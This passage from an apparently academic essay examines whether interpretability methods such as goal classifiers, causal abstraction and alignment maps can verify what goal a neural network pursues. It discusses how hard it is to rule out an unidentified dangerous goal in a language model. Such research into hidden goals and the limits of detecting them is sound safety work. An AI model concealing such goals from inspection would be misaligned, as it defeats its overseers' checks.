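These edits changed how the network got the boxes to the targets, not whether it tried to. The network still solved the level by a worse route, which suggests that something other than the planned route keeps it working toward the same end. Bush and colleagues didn't identify what that is. They found good evidence of a search, but not of the explicitly represented objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires. To show that the network satisfies the program-level predicate, someone would have to find a variable they could reset to make it competently pursue a different end, such as pushing every box into a corner.

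### Classifying activations

Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness in a language model's activations without specifying a goal. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Dense training corrected the model on every token of an answer, while sparse training corrected it on just one or ten randomly chosen tokens. They treated sparse training as an analogue of sparse rewards, which they associate with more goal-directed behavior. They then trained a classifier to tell from a model's activations which kind of training it had received.

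The classifier also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of math problems. It was more than 70% accurate for dense training, and it placed models trained on ten tokens between the dense models and those trained on one token. It classified a model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers as sparse, with about 66% accuracy.

These results show that training leaves detectable traces, but the traces probably have little to do with goals. The average error on a randomly chosen token equals the average error over all tokens. Sparse and dense training therefore push the model toward the same objective and differ mainly in how noisy each correction is. The classifier may be detecting that noise. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that their classifiers might be picking up features of fine-tuning in general.

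A related classifier, which took policies rather than activations as input, failed one of Xu and Rivera's tests. It rated how goal-directed policies were in a game where a taxi picks up and drops off a passenger. Xu and Rivera took trained policies, which specify an action for each of 500 situations, and changed 70 to 80 of the actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. It seemed to be measuring how often a policy kept the taxi in the same place.

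Even a reliable classifier of this kind couldn't show which goal a model has, because none of the classifier's training labels specify a goal. Xu and Rivera's ratio for policies can't show which goal a model has either.

### Goal claims at the end of 2026

By late 2026, researchers had many more tools for examining networks, but no established way to use them to verify claims about a system's goals. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms, and ask whether it makes AI safer. They describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They say it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for serious failures that behavioral tests don't handle well. They propose a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms and stress that researchers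 should be careful about what they conclude from finding information inside a network.

In small game-playing networks, researchers can find internal states that affect where an agent goes or which route it takes, and can partly control the agent by editing them. In language models, Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiments with programming tasks come closest to the program-level predicate, since activations transplanted from one context often triggered the same operation in another. But those activations carried the next step of a task, not its overall purpose. None of these studies found a variable that holds a system's final goal and can be reset to make the system competently pursue a new one.

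Showing that a model lacks a goal is harder still. The program-level predicate is true if any suitable variable exists, so proving it false means ruling out all of them, and a variable can be spread over many parts of a network. In the layer that Mini and colleagues studied, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 11 channels out of 128. They knew they had missed part of the mechanism because moving the cheese worked better than their edits. A developer searching a language model for a dangerous goal that nobody has identified cannot make that comparison, because they do not know what to change in the input.

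## Whether the mechanism is itself uniquely determined

Suppose a developer finds an activation that seems to represent a system's goal. The network contains only numbers, so someone has to supply a translation that specifies which numbers stand for cheese and which for nuts. If any translation is allowed, the network may seem to have a goal that comes only from the translation.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

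Causal abstraction is a formal account of such translations. It starts with a high-level algorithm that has named variables, and a map from the network's activations to those variables. The algorithm describes the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding change in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* as an account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to implement an algorithm.

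Suppose a grid has cheese on one side and a nut on the other, and we tell a mouse which to get. Under our proposed algorithm, the mouse stores the food's name in a variable called "target" and steps to the side where that food is. To test whether some activation is the target, we first tell the mouse to get the nut and record the activation. We then tell it to get the cheese, which is on the left, but overwrite the activation with the recorded value. If the activation is the target, the mouse should step right, toward the nut.

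Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. Two instructions and two layouts give four possible runs, and so 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of runs. An activation with no effect on the mouse would still score 50%, because in eight of the pairs both runs have the same instruction and the swap shouldn't change anything.

These swaps only use values that some input produces. They can't test a mouse that looks for cheese no matter what we tell it, because every swap would replace "cheese" with "cheese". To test that mouse, we have to set the activation to a value that never occurs normally, as the program-level predicate requires.

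A variable may also be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap one or more coordinates and convert the result back into activations. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that computed whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. No sets of neurons behaved like the variables of the expected algorithm, but rotating the activations was enough to reveal those variables.

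### Many explanations of one small network

The instruction-following mouse computes the logical function XOR. Let *a* be 1 if we ask for the nut and 0 if we ask for the cheese, and let *b* be 1 if the nut is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. The mouse steps right exactly when *a* and *b* differ. There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler logical operations, and not all of them have a variable for the target. For instance, a mouse could check separately for "asked for the nut, and it is on the right" and "asked for the cheese, and it is on the right", then step right if either is true.

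Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR and counted the explanations that passed the field's usual tests. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's activations were consistent with an average of about 536 interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543.

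They also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. They tested two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed and found 159 ways to match them to the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each formula.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 if they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 if they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

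Some of these explanations disagree only about where an algorithm is in the network, which matters little to someone asking whether the mouse has a target. The test for circuits is also fairly weak, since it only compares outputs. But interchange interventions are a stricter test, and two different algorithms passed it perfectly in the same network.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if the ones we have let us predict and control the network. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to edit a model, but it doesn't help someone who has to prove that the model pursues one goal rather than another.

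### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts of finite length are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
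- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mostly on the first two conditions on the layers. Because a layer's activations determine the input, the map can compute the value each of the algorithm's variables should have and give it a separate coordinate. Because every output can be produced by some activations in the layer, the map can turn the coordinates back into activations that produce the output the algorithm would give after a swap.

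The copying mouse shows how this works. Suppose the signals from its eyes can be any numbers, and it steps toward the side with the stronger signal. Normally the signals are (1, 0) when the cheese is on the left and (0, 1) when it is on the right. We can choose a map that gives these and two other settings the following labels:

| Signals (left eye, right eye) | Label | Step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | cheese on the left, target is cheese | left |
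| (0, 1) | cheese on the right, target is cheese | right |
| (0, 2) | cheese on the left, target is nut | right |
| (2, 0) | cheese on the right, target is nut | left |

Under this map, the copying mouse has a target. If we change the target to "nut" and keep the cheese in the same place, the signals change from (1, 0) to (0, 2) or from (0, 1) to (2, 0), and the mouse goes to the nut every time. It now passes the program-level predicate that it failed before, but only because the map uses the cheese's location to set signals that send the mouse the other way.

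If every network that computes a function implements every algorithm for it, then any two networks with the same function implement the same algorithms. "Implements an algorithm with a target variable" would then have the same truth value for any behavioral twins that meet the theorem's assumptions. A mechanism premise that allows every map therefore adds nothing to the facts about behavior, and the claim "this activation encodes the goal" has little content until someone specifies which maps are allowed.

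Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be learned. In one task, a language model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable that records the order of the names. They used a nonlinear map to align this algorithm perfectly with models whose weights were still random. For a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. In a different task, maps for a small random network scored over 80%.

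The theorem doesn't cover these random networks, because they can't perform the task. Their high scores suggest that a powerful map can do much of the computation itself. But for one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first input, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear maps weren't powerful enough.

### Rocks that compute

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for decades. As Geiger and colleagues recount, Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) attacked the idea that a physical system implements a computation whenever we can map its states to the computation's states. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If we label the first as a program's first state, the next as its second, and so on, the rock seems to be running the program.

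Chalmers replied that a physical system implements a computation only if it has parts that correspond to the parts of the computation's states and affect one another in the same way, including in situations that never arise. The labels on the rock describe only what the rock happens to do. If we changed one of the rock's states, nothing would make it enter the state the program requires next.

Causal abstraction has similar requirements, so Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger version of the argument. They accept that a network implements all these algorithms, because anyone with the map could control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains what a system does. For example, we can send the copying mouse to the nut by changing its "target", but that doesn't explain why it normally goes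 to the cheese.

### What the repairs cost

The most common repair is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This is enough to separate the copying mouse from the planning mouse. Let *d* be the copying mouse's left signal minus its right signal, so *d* is 1 when the cheese is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. Under a linear map, changing the target from cheese to nut adds the same amount *k* to *d* in both cases. To send the mouse to the nut each time, we would need

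1 + k < 0 and −1 + k > 0,

which is impossible. The planning mouse still passes.

A network that stores a variable nonlinearly would wrongly fail this test. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found variables stored this way in a pretrained large language model, but that researchers have found some in small networks trained to repeat sequences.

Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but no other part of the model uses its output, so the model's behavior doesn't change. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can combine the two by using a direction halfway between them.

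Suppose the neuron is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. The verb direction is −0.5 in both cases, so the model writes "is". It would write "are" only if that value were above 0. If we take the combined coordinate from a sentence about a woman and put it into one about a man, both values rise by 1. The verb direction is now 0.5, so the model writes "are". It looks as if the model chooses the verb by gender, which it never does.

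Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such "parasite features" in trained models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Similarly, a swap that seems to change a system's goal might combine a direction that records an instruction the system ignores with an unrelated direction that affects its behavior. To exclude these cases, we would have to require that the system itself connects the two directions, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that such a connection is hard to define in a deep network.

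We could instead allow every map but penalize complicated ones. The experiments on naming the recipient give this some support, since simpler maps were enough after the model had more training. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Méloux and colleagues had the same difficulty with circuits. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one. Applying Occam's razor to reward functions led to similar trouble.

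Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define when two interpretations are equivalent instead of choosing a single explanation. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate whether two networks share an interpretation, they vary the parts of each network that don't affect its behavior on the task, then check whether variants of the same network have more similar activations than variants of different networks.

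They tested the measure on six hand-written methods for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sorted the list and two counted its entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks with different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting network and a counting network scored 0.01. The measure can therefore detect broad differences between networks that give nearly the same answers.

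This approach still requires someone to choose a level of detail and a class of maps. If every map is allowed, the equivalence classes become useless, for the reason given by Sutter, Minder and colleagues' theorem. We also can't tell from the score what the shared interpretation is. If we already knew that one mouse was looking for cheese, a high score could support saying the same of another, but we would need some other way to establish what the first mouse was looking for.

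A fourth repair is to test the map on new inputs. In the recipient task, maps trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with other names. Geiger and colleagues also favor this approach, because a child who really solves a problem by checking whether two things are the same should be able to handle arrows after practicing with faces. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would do on unfamiliar versions of a task.

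Generalization is good evidence that a map didn't just memorize its training examples. But it can't rule out the map in Sutter, Minder and colleagues' theorem, because that map works for every possible input. A generalization test measures whether someone can learn a map from some inputs and use it on others, which depends on the inputs they choose and the kind of map they train.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue more optimistically that each network has a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behavior in terms of the structure it has learned. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations layer by layer, not just its outputs. This requirement would exclude many explanations that only reproduce behavior. But "the target is cheese" isn't an activation, so we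 have to decide which activations would count as a match before we can make the comparison.

### What an internal state stands for

Researchers who agreed on a map might still disagree about what kind of state they had found. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of belief and acceptance. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Either state would guide what she says and have to fit with her other commitments. Philosophers tell them apart by varying the situation, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can make this distinction.

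Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it may plan to end a line with one word while another possible rhyme still influences what it writes. They argue that this need not mean the model lacks the commitment to a plan that intention requires, since people also keep a fallback in mind and choose plans that leave it open. They recommend studying a model's behavior in many contexts alongside its mechanism.

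For the mouse, this would mean checking whether a variable labeled "target" still guides it after it has eaten, or when the cheese might be bait. The complete input-output function covers these cases, so Friedman and Duede's argument mostly concerns behavior that nobody has observed, and it doesn't show that behavior alone determines what the mouse wants.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise two further objections to looking for goals inside a system. Different systems may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend partly on the surroundings. They imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. Nothing inside the mouse represents cheese as such, but we might still naturally say it is looking for cheese. They also cite research on real mice whose neurons tracked the animal's progress through a task, which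 suggests that an animal can reach a goal without representing it.

To support the first objection, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained probes to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the weights lacked the information, because they determine the network's outputs, and running the network on a few examples would presumably reveal its task. The experiment does show that a probe can miss something the weights determine.

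### Choosing a map and choosing a planner

The theorem by Sutter, Minder and colleagues has the same form as Armstrong and Mindermann's, with algorithms in place of reward functions and maps in place of planners.

| | Inferring a goal from behavior | Inferring a goal from mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer knows | The policy | The activations and the effects of changing them |
| What the observer has to choose | A planner | An alignment map |
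| If every choice is allowed | Every reward function fits | Every algorithm for the task fits |
| If the choice is restricted | Behavioral twins get the same verdict | Behavioral twins can get different verdicts |

A choice of map is somewhat easier to test, because a map learned from data may fail on new inputs, as the maps in the recipient task did. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, by contrast, never make a wrong prediction about behavior.

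But after choosing a map, we still have to choose a planner. Suppose we multiply the planning mouse's scores by −1, which is a linear map. We can then describe the same mouse as giving cheese a negative score and taking the step with the lower score. Both descriptions pass every interchange test, because any change to the scores has the same effect on the mouse's steps in both.

When Méloux and colleagues counted explanations of their networks, they ignored differences that came only from swapping the labels 0 and 1. This makes sense for logic gates, but for the mouse, the labels determine whether it likes cheese or hates it. Someone who knows the whole mechanism and allows only linear maps still needs a standard of rationality to choose between the two interpretations.
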